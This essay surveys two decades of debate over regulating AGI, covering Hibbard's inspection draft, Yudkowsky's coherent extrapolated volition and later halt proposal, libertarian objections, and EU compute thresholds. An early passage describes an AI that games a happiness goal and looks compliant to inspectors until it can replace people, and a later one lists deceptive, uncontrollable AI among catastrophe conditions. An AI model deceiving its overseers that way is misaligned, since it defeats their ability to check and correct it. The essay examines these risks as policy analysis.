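
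Yudkowsky replied within two hours, criticizing the happiness clause. He argued that a machine could satisfy it by drugging everyone into euphoria, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces and voices. The machine would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people. Inspectors would therefore see a law-abiding system and contented humans, and longer testing would not reveal the flaw.

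Hibbard answered that a truly intelligent mind would learn what happiness involves, such as family, food, freedom and friends, and would learn that drug addiction makes people miserable. He said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This answer does not fix the clause, because a machine could understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue the signals that its training had rewarded. Hibbard would reject the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound, but his draft had the machine value only the sound.

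Yudkowsky won that argument, but it applied only to the part of the draft that tried to define a safe AI. The limit on computing power, the chip certificates and the embedded inspectors do not depend on that definition. He had other objections to a simple limit, above all that countries or groups that ignored it would get ahead. He also said that if he were "given to trying to pass regulations, which I'm not", he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement design because it was always fatal. This answered his own challenge, though he seems not to have noticed. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would make AI safe by eliminating intelligence.

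### "The illusion of infallibility"

In the same message, Yudkowsky also discussed democracy itself. He wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility", and said that it instead conferred "faith and the illusion of infallibility". He considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He thought people who felt that the voters' indignation had made them righteous would lack the humility to survive the singularity.

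The problem he had in mind is real. An election gives legislators the right to decide, and it is easy to mistake this for being correct. In most areas of policy the mistake is not fatal, because a bad law does visible harm and the next legislature can repeal it. But a majority vote cannot change how a machine will behave, and if AGI caused human extinction, no legislature would be left to correct the mistake.

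Yet people who feel specially competent can fall into the same illusion without being elected. Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2001 that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works badly as a social process, because it breaks down as soon as a second person says it. Hibbard told the list that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. In a later note on his critique, he accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process", which reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. Hughes made a similar comparison in 2010, but neither comparison shows that Yudkowsky was wrong about what Congress understood.

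### Serving everyone without asking them

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would give the public a say, but not a vote, in what the first superintelligence does. Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. The AI would model people's minds in detail and work out their volitions in the same way, including on moral questions they have never considered.

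Many of these predictions would be uncertain. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where a person's future wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Strong, clear wishes would count for more than weak, confused ones, so a muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a firm one of 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely. Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules for weighing wishes belonged to a possible later arrangement, and that the first AI should mainly find out what kind of program humanity would want to run, which might not be an AI at all.

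Yudkowsky thought direct voting was a bad idea for the time being because people's decisions do not match their volitions. Someone who wants a diamond may choose box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He expected people to take over by voting once they were wise enough for their decisions and volitions to agree.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote on the outcome than anyone else. To test his own fairness, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them not to write their religion into it, so he concluded that he could not write his own convictions into his. For that reason he refused to include even a bill of rights, although he admitted that without one, 80 per cent of humanity might choose to disenfranchise the other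 20. The safeguard would be an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and approve or reject it.

Congress answers only to Americans, while this procedure would consult everyone alive. That is a serious advantage if AGI will affect the whole world.

But nobody outside the project would have agreed to it. Yudkowsky held that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for the machine because it could read minds far better than any politician. The people who decide to build the machine and switch it on have no such ability, so they are in the politician's position, and Fred may well be protesting. They would also choose the Last Judge, and Yudkowsky suggested that they might try up to three versions if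 the first result was bad.

When a questioner objected that humanity ought to solve its own problems, Yudkowsky said that the Singularity Institute and its donors were human too, and could take the moral responsibility. He thought of the project as "emergency first aid". This argument also depends on a takeoff too fast to consult the public, because a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without permission but has to ask one who is awake. With more time, people could vote on whether to run the procedure, much as they vote on constitutions whose legal details they cannot judge.

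Hibbard (2005) made the practical side of the objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. He argued that if Friendly AI supporters stayed out of politics, their plan could work only if the institute built AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Defense Department. Even if it did, he wrote, the government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison, as he said had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. If the procedure found no coherent wishes and shut itself down, nothing would stop somebody else from building an AI that didn't use the procedure.

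Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the institute intended to "take over the world before governments have time to react" and, if not, who except a government could enforce its design. For Yudkowsky, programmers took over the world when they wrote their own values into the machine, which his procedure was meant to prevent. A government that saw a private group about to launch a superintelligence would probably not make that distinction.

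### How many people must cooperate

In a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more strategic reason for staying out of politics. He sorted strategies by how many people have to go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the support of most of a large body, such as the voters of a country or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

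He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeeded, but a movement took decades to grow from its first members into a force that could defeat its opponents, and it also needed luck and a public willing to listen. History books make this look easier because they leave out most of the movements that achieved nothing. He advised people not to attempt it unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and warned that one life would not be enough. Raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but easier than achieving global political change.

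The chapter is less hostile to legislation than Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He wrote that laws might help, even without preventing every mistake, if the first AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones. Laws could, for instance, make researchers report their safety strategies or punish those whose AIs did damage. But he thought the first AI to improve itself rapidly might have a decisive advantage, in which case how well the law worked on the others would matter very little.

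Hughes's inspectorate is a majoritarian strategy, which needs most laboratories to comply. If one hidden laboratory is enough to cause the disaster, the inspectorate needs nearly all of them to comply. A local strategy, in which a single group acts, avoids this difficulty, but only if that group can solve the problem.

### From no regulation to a worldwide halt

By 2023 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to work out how to make AGI friendly in time. That March, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He responded in *Time* magazine that this was not enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use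 to train an AI, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

Two years later he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They propose an international ban under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI techniques.

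This reverses much of what he wrote in 2001, when he called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility" because there was no "we" that could decide on it. He wanted anybody who claimed to be able to halt the growth of computing power to first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, as a test case. No one has done that, and the halt he now proposes is about as difficult. He also warned that a ban would stop the academic exchange of safety ideas and hand AI to whoever ignored the law, and he saw no benefit in delay, which is the purpose of the halt.

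Part of the reason is that AI has developed differently than Yudkowsky expected. In 2001 he thought it would eventually come within reach of "a lone hacker in a basement", and no government can inspect every basement. The strongest models have instead needed thousands of specialised chips in large buildings, which governments can find. Hibbard had predicted this in 2003 when he defended his draft. Yudkowsky's proposals are now closer to that draft than to his own position at the time, except that Hibbard would have let a government project continue and Yudkowsky would not.

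He also lost confidence in the people he had trusted to lead, and by 2023 he thought the leading laboratories were heading for disaster with no workable plan. His opinion of the public improved. In *Time* he wrote that, according to friends, people outside the industry who heard for the first time that AGI might cause extinction said that perhaps nobody should build it. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

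He still doubts that officials can tell a safe design from an unsafe one. He now doubts that developers can either, because modern AI systems grow through training and their own engineers cannot read what they have learned. So he asks governments to stop the work instead of licensing the good projects. He said in *Time* that if he could write any law he liked, he might exempt AIs trained only on biology, and not to the point where they could talk or plan, but he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the rule.

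The halt therefore comes much closer to the standard he set in 2001. An inspector can count chips and a court can verify the count, and if nobody trains a superintelligence, nobody has to judge whether it is Friendly. Officials would still need some technical skill to know how far to lower the ceiling, but that is much easier than judging Friendliness. Before ending the halt, however, a government would have to decide that a design was safe enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the halt to make people more intelligent, as Hughes had suggested at the Singularity Summit in 2007.

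## The libertarian transhumanist case against regulation

Libertarian transhumanists shared Yudkowsky's early distrust of regulation, though most did not share his fear of AGI. They objected to controls on new technology in general, and developed their arguments in debates over pesticides, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology before applying them to AI. The main texts are by Max More; Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason*; and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee who sat on the board of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit.

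More's 2005 statement of principle does not mention AI. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, gave intelligent machines about a page. He doubted that they would take over, because the people who currently rule the world did not get there by being clever. But politicians and their rivals are about equally clever, so their example doesn't show what a large difference in intelligence would do. Humans are much cleverer than chimpanzees, and they decide what happens to chimpanzees. Bailey wrote directly about AGI in 2007, and he and More have both done so since 2023.

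### The Proactionary Principle

More based the rule in *The Proactionary Principle* largely on discussions at a 2004 Extropy Institute conference, where Bailey and Kurzweil were among the keynote participants. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties include. One well-known version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Declaration, calls for precautions when an activity poses a threat, even before scientists have established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

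More's revised *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden on whoever proposes a restriction. That person must count the benefits people would lose, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. More would consider restrictions only where the possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, and would keep them proportionate and review them later. He thought a strict precautionary rule, applied in the past, would have denied people chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

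These instructions conflict when applied to AGI. More gave irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and would discount a danger only as far as people could adapt to it, which favours guarding against extinction. But he also gave priority to immediate threats over distant ones, and to more certain threats over less certain ones. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could use the principle to justify strict controls, while someone who thinks the danger is science fiction could use it to reject them. Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, because a project that nobody can prove safe or dangerous is stopped under Hibbard's rule and allowed under More's.

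The principle also calls for decision-makers to hear from everyone a technology might affect, but More (2006) told them to rely on science instead of popular perception and not to let people's fears guide them. Hibbard, by contrast, had counted on frightened voters to make politicians act.

### What officials cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, so no central authority can collect it. Libertarians apply this to technology and add that some knowledge can only be learned by trying things and seeing what goes wrong. Bailey took this second point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that demanding trials without errors would stop people from reducing the dangers they already live with. In Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, Bailey used this argument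 against a Hawaii bill that would have made developers prove their AI safe and let a state office decide when they could offer it to consumers.

Bailey also thinks people are bad at predicting disasters. In Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, he recalled that Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at three to one against human survival, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich later predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s. The 2023 open letter called for developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident the systems would do good, which Bailey thought required nearly perfect foresight. His examples are less reassuring than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Russell was also speaking a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, when fear was reasonable.

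Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to make AGI safe. Bailey thought people learn how by releasing imperfect systems and correcting them, as OpenAI said it was doing. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who saw no point in designing controls before anyone knew how future systems would fail. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, accepted learning from mistakes that do local damage, but not from mistakes that could cause global ruin. Bailey would presumably reply that GPT-4, which the letter used as its benchmark, could not cause ruin on that scale. That is true of GPT-4, but he offered no way to tell when a later model could.

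### The cost of delay

More's strongest argument is that people die while others deliberate. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he told Yudkowsky in an online debate that failing to use AGI is also a risk, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help to prevent it. The entrepreneur Peter Voss made a similar appeal at the 2007 Summit, asking the audience, as Bailey reported, to imagine AIs doing the work of 100,000 scientists on ageing, day and night.

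Suppose that ageing kills 40 million people a year and that AGI would end those deaths at once. A year's delay would then lead to 40 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. The delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This calculation counts only people now alive, and it assumes that AGI would cure ageing immediately, an assumption that favours More's argument. His argument is therefore weak against a delay that makes even a modest difference to safety, though it is strong against one that achieves nothing. The two sides dispute whether regulators could make that difference.

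Reynolds thought strict rules for new risks could raise total risk, because people keep using older, more dangerous things in the meantime. Hughes answered such complaints by pointing out that large, regulated laboratories produced most twentieth-century innovation. He expected public money for safe and defensive technology to stimulate innovation more than the rules slowed it.

The history is broadly right, but it shows only that innovation can survive regulation. Many of those laboratories also had generous government funding, which may have mattered more than the rules. Hibbard had cited the public's success in stopping new nuclear plants as an example of politics working, whereas More cites American nuclear regulation as a classic example of the harmful kind. Which of them is right depends partly on how dangerous the plants would have been compared with the coal that power companies burned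 instead.

### Liability and the missing market

In a comment under Wood's post, More said he would hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. *The Proactionary Principle* prefers the common law to precaution because courts make people pay for injuries in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. Bailey also thought product liability and other existing rules covered most of what AI would do.

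Courts and insurers can deal with harm only if someone survives to make a claim. Hughes made this point about insurance in 2002, and in 2007 he argued that no market would pay for prevention either. As evidence, he said that about a dozen infectious diseases cause two thirds of deaths in the developing world, but drug companies research few of them because they could not recover their investment. He made one exception, for anti-virus software, which he thought might offer a private model for AI preparedness.

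That exception suggests a limit to what the market will provide. A business will pay to protect itself against ordinary failures, including failures of AI. It has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the risk that everyone dies, because it would bear the cost while the whole world shared the benefit. Hughes makes a good argument for public spending on safety research, but it does not show that officials would spend the money well or that they should also license developers.

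### Capture and the California bills

More warned Wood not to ignore agencies' incentives or the likelihood of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. He recommended the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how interest groups use government to gain advantages. The investment firm a16z makes the same case with the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competition. In the AI version, people who sincerely fear AI give cover to companies that want rules to keep out rivals. The firm has its own interests in the matter because it invests in technology companies, and it concedes that exposing people's motives does not answer their arguments.

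Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. From the New World's *AI 2027* cites an estimate that a single US reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours of work, which a giant company would hardly notice but a startup might not survive. That rule was a weak example, since the version the government proposed in 2024 covered only developers with enormous amounts of computing power. Bailey quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if the law holds the maker of a general-purpose model liable for other people's misuse, only big businesses with many lawyers will make such models. Howard's argument is a problem for More, who wants to rely on liability. More could limit liability to harms the maker should have foreseen, but companies would still need lawyers to argue about which harms were foreseeable.

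Hughes acknowledged that regulatory capture happens. He complained that the Codex Alimentarius, the international body that sets food standards, consulted corporate spokesmen far more than public health advocates. As a remedy, he proposed that popular movements keep pressuring agencies after creating them. Such pressure is hard to sustain when the subject is technical and companies lobby constantly.

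The events of 2026 at first seem to fit the libertarians' prediction. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The original 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct.

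SB 813 fits the theory better than AB 1405 does. Private certifiers that depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. SB 813's defence against lawsuits is also worth most to the companies with the most to lose. AB 1405's rules for auditors, however, make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one. National rules could benefit OpenAI by replacing a patchwork of stricter state laws, but a company that feared AGI and did not want to fall behind would also ask for them, to bind its rivals to precautions it wanted to take anyway.

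OpenAI's earlier conduct counts against a simple account of regulatory capture. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which Bailey thought would leave only big business able to build AI models, and argued that the federal government should handle the matter. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured the amended bill, which the governor vetoed. If strict rules mainly protected the largest companies, OpenAI should have welcomed this bill. It seems instead to favour whichever rules would burden it least.

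Company support for a bill shows neither regulatory capture nor real concern. Capture happens to an agency, and it can be detected by looking at who appoints and pays the inspectors, whether small developers get exemptions, and what happens when a leading company breaks the rules. The libertarian alternative that Max More suggested, which was industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards in place of restrictions, would not avoid this problem, because companies that regulate themselves do not need to capture an agency.

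### The state as the greater danger

In 2007 Bailey heard the engineer J. Storrs Hall repeat Hanson's remark that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and are not all dead. Hall thought this was partly because of transparency, such as outside audits. Bailey replied in his report that governments are superhuman psychopaths too. He put deaths from violence in the twentieth century at 262 million and said governments had caused most of them with fairly crude technology. He therefore did not think Hughes's suggestion that only governments should own superintelligence would solve the problem.

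The other libertarians feared particular kinds of state control. Reynolds considered a policy of restricting nanotechnology to secret military work, and imagined weapons that altered brain chemistry to make whole populations "love Big Brother". Max More expected a global regulator to impose the strictest country's policies on everyone, and doubted that it would catch terrorists, since they would not submit their devices for approval.

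This argument is strongest against Hughes's proposal for worldwide surveillance of computer networks, with military force as a last resort. He replied that open societies are safer, but an agency with those powers would make a society less open. The libertarians were less convincing about who should hold the power instead. Bailey doubted that anyone could permanently stop psychopaths from building AI in secret, so he hoped the Singularity Institute would build a friendly one first. But a superintelligence strong enough to protect the world from rival AIs would have more power than any government he was worried about.

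A recent case offers some evidence for both sides. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over questions such as whether the armed forces may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. On 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is sceptical of AI regulation but not a transhumanist, wrote in Hyperdimensional that the government's actions against the industry had confirmed many of his fears. The episode shows a government using its power over suppliers against a developer. But the government did not need an AGI regulator to do this, so the absence of oversight laws would not have protected Anthropic. A court also restrained the government, which is the sort of accountability that Hughes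 wanted.

### Limited controls: Reynolds and Kurzweil

Reynolds thought that nobody could enforce a ban on nanotechnology, but he did not oppose all regulation. UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002) reported that he wanted modest government rules and open professional conduct so that the public would trust the field. He also accepted that a moratorium on a particular kind of work might one day be appropriate, as it had been in the early years of genetic engineering. His position is closer to Hughes's than his criticism of bans suggests.

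In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil rejected Joy's proposal to relinquish whole fields of research, arguing that it would deprive people of cures, require a totalitarian government to enforce, and drive research underground. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular dangerous steps and continue the rest. His main example was the Foresight Institute's guideline that engineers should not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. When he and Joy objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome, they called for agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications.

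This approach works best when engineers can remove the dangerous feature without losing what they want from the technology. A nanotechnology factory, for example, does not need machines that can replicate in the wild. With AGI, the obvious feature to remove is the ability to improve itself, but Kurzweil expected that ability to bring the Singularity and did not propose giving it up. He thought that no purely technical safeguard would contain a machine more intelligent than humans, and hoped that AI would absorb human values by developing throughout an open society. His position on AGI was therefore closer to More's than to Joy's.

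### Libertarian writing since 2023

Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He thought its threshold, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague, and that anyone who paused would fall behind those who did not. In an essay that year, More contrasted existential risk with "existential opportunity", and Wood's post was a reply to that essay. More had drawn on the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight must hold and are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a probability of one half for each gives a combined chance of about 0.4 per cent.

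Wood objected that there are several separate routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities should accumulate. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each give a total of nearly 19 per cent. The multiplication is also flawed because the conditions are not independent. An AI that improves itself and deceives people is much more likely to be uncontrollable. More admitted in his comment that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up presenting a list of obstacles to disaster instead. He accepted Wood's method for the full range of AI risks but defended his own for the scenario in which AI kills everyone.

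More also denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible. His essay recommended measures that would slow development compared with doing nothing, and he objected chiefly to a central "Department of AI". He had similarly allowed in 2006 that agencies might have a role if they followed the Proactionary Principle. He has since published two essays on a slower Singularity in *Extropic Thoughts*, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" (both 2025). A slower one would make learning by trial and error safer, but it would also give officials the time that Goertzel and Hibbard thought regulation needed.

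Bailey has moved further. In 2007 he urged readers to support the Singularity Institute, but by 2023 he was warning them about doomsayers and quoting Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. Much of the change was Yudkowsky's, since he had gone from pursuing a private research project to demanding a worldwide halt. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) called the plan in Yudkowsky and Soares's book an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress. That summer the magazine's editor in chief, Mangu-Ward, continued the theme in *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), writing that Senator Bernie Sanders in particular certainly could not control it.

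Mindplex reports that at the January 2026 debate Yudkowsky again defended a treaty backed by airstrikes, while other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards, including a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Layers work well against accidents, which seldom get through all of them, but are less reliable against an intelligent opponent looking for a way through. Somebody must also pay for the immune system, so Hughes's point about the missing market applies here too.

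## Can a government define and detect AGI research?

Hughes and Hibbard wanted rules that would bind anyone doing a certain kind of research, and Yudkowsky has wanted one since 2023. To enforce such a rule, officials must be able to define the research it covers and find the people doing it. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments could do either. They published their argument in 2012 in the IEET's own journal, under the heading "The (unlikely) prospect of government controls on AGI development".

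### No test for AGI

Goertzel and Pitt thought AGI was different from narrow AI, software that handles one kind of task. But they knew of no test that could separate narrow AI from a "proto-AGI" system well on its way to human-level intelligence. They asked how clever a search engine, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before the government banned it. A dozen AGI experts had recently met to devise such tests but reached no definite conclusion. An earlier workshop funded by the US Naval Research Office had made even less progress.

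OpenCog illustrates how hard it is to detect AGI research. Its developers were building it to lead to AGI, but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and some had been developed largely for that use. An official inspecting one of those modules could not have told from the code whether it was AGI research.

A law can work even when the thing it regulates has no sharp boundary. People mature gradually, but legislatures can set an age of adulthood that works because officials can check a date of birth. Officials have no comparable way to check general intelligence. A workable rule must rely on something they can measure that rises roughly with the danger.

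### Before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment"

Goertzel and Pitt also expected the politics to go wrong. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957, in which an achievement would convince the public and policymakers that useful, human-level AGI might be only years away.

Before that moment, they thought, a ban would look absurd because it would restrict useful products. They could not imagine the US government forcing people to switch from Google to AltaVista, a 1990s search engine, on the grounds that Google's language processing was a step towards AGI. Wall Street firms would not give up their AI trading systems while foreign competitors kept theirs. To enforce a ban, an inspector would have to stop a hedge fund's programmer from replacing approved statistical code with a better learning algorithm. A limit on the intelligence of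 video game characters would lead to illegal games with smarter characters.

After an AGI "Sputnik moment", some nations might ban AGI research, but others would go ahead because the benefits would be obvious. The technology would change faster than diplomats could negotiate. Other countries can detect nuclear tests from far away, but a secret AGI programme would be much harder to discover. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that a failed ban could be riskier than no ban, because it would move the work from cooperating developed countries to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics. They allowed that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to agree treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

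The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably the closest thing to such a moment so far, and much of the prediction has been correct. No major country has banned AGI research, and the leading ones are competing in it. The European Union did pass a law in 2024 that covers the most capable AI models, but it neither bans AGI research nor tries to define it.

### Why the argument is weaker against oversight

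Oversight can work with a much cruder definition of AGI research than a ban can, because its mistakes do less harm. If a ban covers a harmless project by mistake, society loses whatever the project would have produced. The same mistake adds only some expense and paperwork when developers just have to register, admit inspectors and report test results.

Goertzel and Pitt's argument is mostly about bans. They also worried that regulation might push development into more permissive countries or underground, but left open whether it would. Since they thought a ban very unlikely, they considered it more practical to ask how to manage and guide AGI.

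Goertzel and Pitt were also sceptical of leaving AGI to self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". Outsiders might use force against such a group, someone might subvert its leaders, or a member might defect for money or power. This argument counts against the Singularity Institute's plan and the single government project in the strict version of Hibbard's draft. Goertzel and Pitt preferred open development, though they accepted that terrorists might copy an open design. They said that nobody could rigorously weigh the dangers of open and closed development against each other.

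In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) argued that technological safeguards could control dangerous technology only with "a worldwide police state", and perhaps not even then, because rebels would develop countermeasures. The alternative he took most seriously was an AI somewhat smarter than people that would watch for dangerous research and would not try to improve itself. It would allow a move towards superintelligence only if the vast majority of people agreed. He called it "AI Big Brother" and did not much like the idea. The 2012 paper revived it as an "AGI Nanny" and raised the question of how such a machine could come to power ethically. Building the Nanny would also require solving much of the problem it was supposed to give people time to solve.

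As an AGI developer, Goertzel had a stake in the conclusion that governments could not stop AGI research. The last of the nine recommendations in the 2012 paper was to develop advanced AGI sooner, on the grounds that computers and programming tools were improving, so the same ideas would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022 and leave more time to study ethics. This argument poses a difficulty for anyone who wants a pause, because if a government stops AI training but chip-making continues, developers will have much more powerful machines when the pause ends.

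### Experts in place of a definition

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reviewed researchers' proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. They repeated Goertzel and Pitt's points about definition and negotiation but favoured regulation, arguing that governments had successfully brought many other technologies under international rules and that an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They admitted that they did not know which kind of regulation would work best, and that practical obstacles might make regulation infeasible.

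Several proposals rely on expert judgement instead of a definition of AGI research. Universities already have review boards that must approve medical and social research on people, and Yampolskiy helped propose similar boards for AGI. These boards could supervise a project, limit its funding or ban part of it. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. A writer named Wilson proposed a treaty under which a panel of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If there was, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it.

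A board can handle an unfamiliar case better than a fixed rule. But it sees only the projects that developers submit or inspectors discover, and developers can't be sure in advance which projects they must submit. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that rules may fail if developers think the danger is exaggerated and follow only the letter of the law.

The survey reported the common view that a state could hide an AGI project more easily than a nuclear one, which needs a large infrastructure. But it also pointed out that the most advanced research tends to need major investments, which governments might notice without mass surveillance, and this point has held up better than the common view.

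### A threshold instead of a definition

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) calculations, a quantity that officials can measure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold ten times higher.

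The Act's threshold answers part of Goertzel and Pitt's objection, because nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI or whether its developer wants it to be. The duty to notify also gives officials early warning of a training run, which Hughes's scheme did not clearly provide. The European threshold counts the total computation used in training, whereas Hibbard's 2003 draft limited how fast a machine could calculate, so a developer could have complied by running a slower machine for longer.

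Computation is still only a rough measure of danger. Some developers may use it better than others, and some systems become more capable by doing more calculation while answering a question, which a limit on training does not count. The Act partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and by letting the Commission designate a model below it, using evidence such as test results and numbers of users. After failing to find a single test, the AGI experts recommended a similar approach, in which officials would judge the results of several rigorous evaluations together. Officials would then need the skill to make that judgement as well as the ability to find the project.

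### What a data centre reveals

Hughes also expected AI research to be hard to detect, so he called the idea of a "facility" irrelevant and proposed monitoring computer networks. This was a reasonable guess in 2007, and Goertzel had also written that a small group could achieve AGI.

The companies that train the strongest models now use sites that demand nearly a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a site that needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and planning permission, and outside researchers already track the construction of the largest ones using satellite images and public permits. Goertzel and Pitt were therefore wrong, at least about frontier training, to expect that monitoring would be "next to impossible" after a Sputnik moment.

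A project can exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations at a site that draws far less than a gigawatt. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, 1,000 high-end AI chips running at full speed would reach the threshold in about four months. With their cooling they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes. A gigawatt site could power about 700,000 such chips and, in principle, do the same work in four hours. Real training runs are less efficient, and newer chips do more with each watt, but neither changes the comparison much. A satellite would easily find the gigawatt site but would probably miss the 1,000 chips in an ordinary commercial data centre.

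To find the smaller project, a government would need sales records from chip makers and customer records from companies that rent out computing power. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so a government could collect these records, though smugglers and resellers would leave gaps in them.

Inspectors cannot tell from outside how even the largest site is being used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions for users of an old one. They would need the operator's logs, or devices on the chips that record their use. Companies and armies would fear that inspections would expose their secrets. Hughes cited a study arguing that inspectors could verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention without learning commercial or military secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar idea from the researcher Carl Shulman, that AI inspectors could have full access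 to a site but report only treaty violations. Both sides would have to trust the inspector's software, but they might agree to that more easily than to admitting human inspectors who could spy for the other side.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

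Suppose a developer first achieves some dangerous capability with 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, it will fall tenfold in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, slightly faster than the top of Epoch AI's range, this takes log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years. After that, another developer can reproduce the capability without reaching the threshold. If the capability first needed 10^27 operations, the threshold would cover it for about 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster one.

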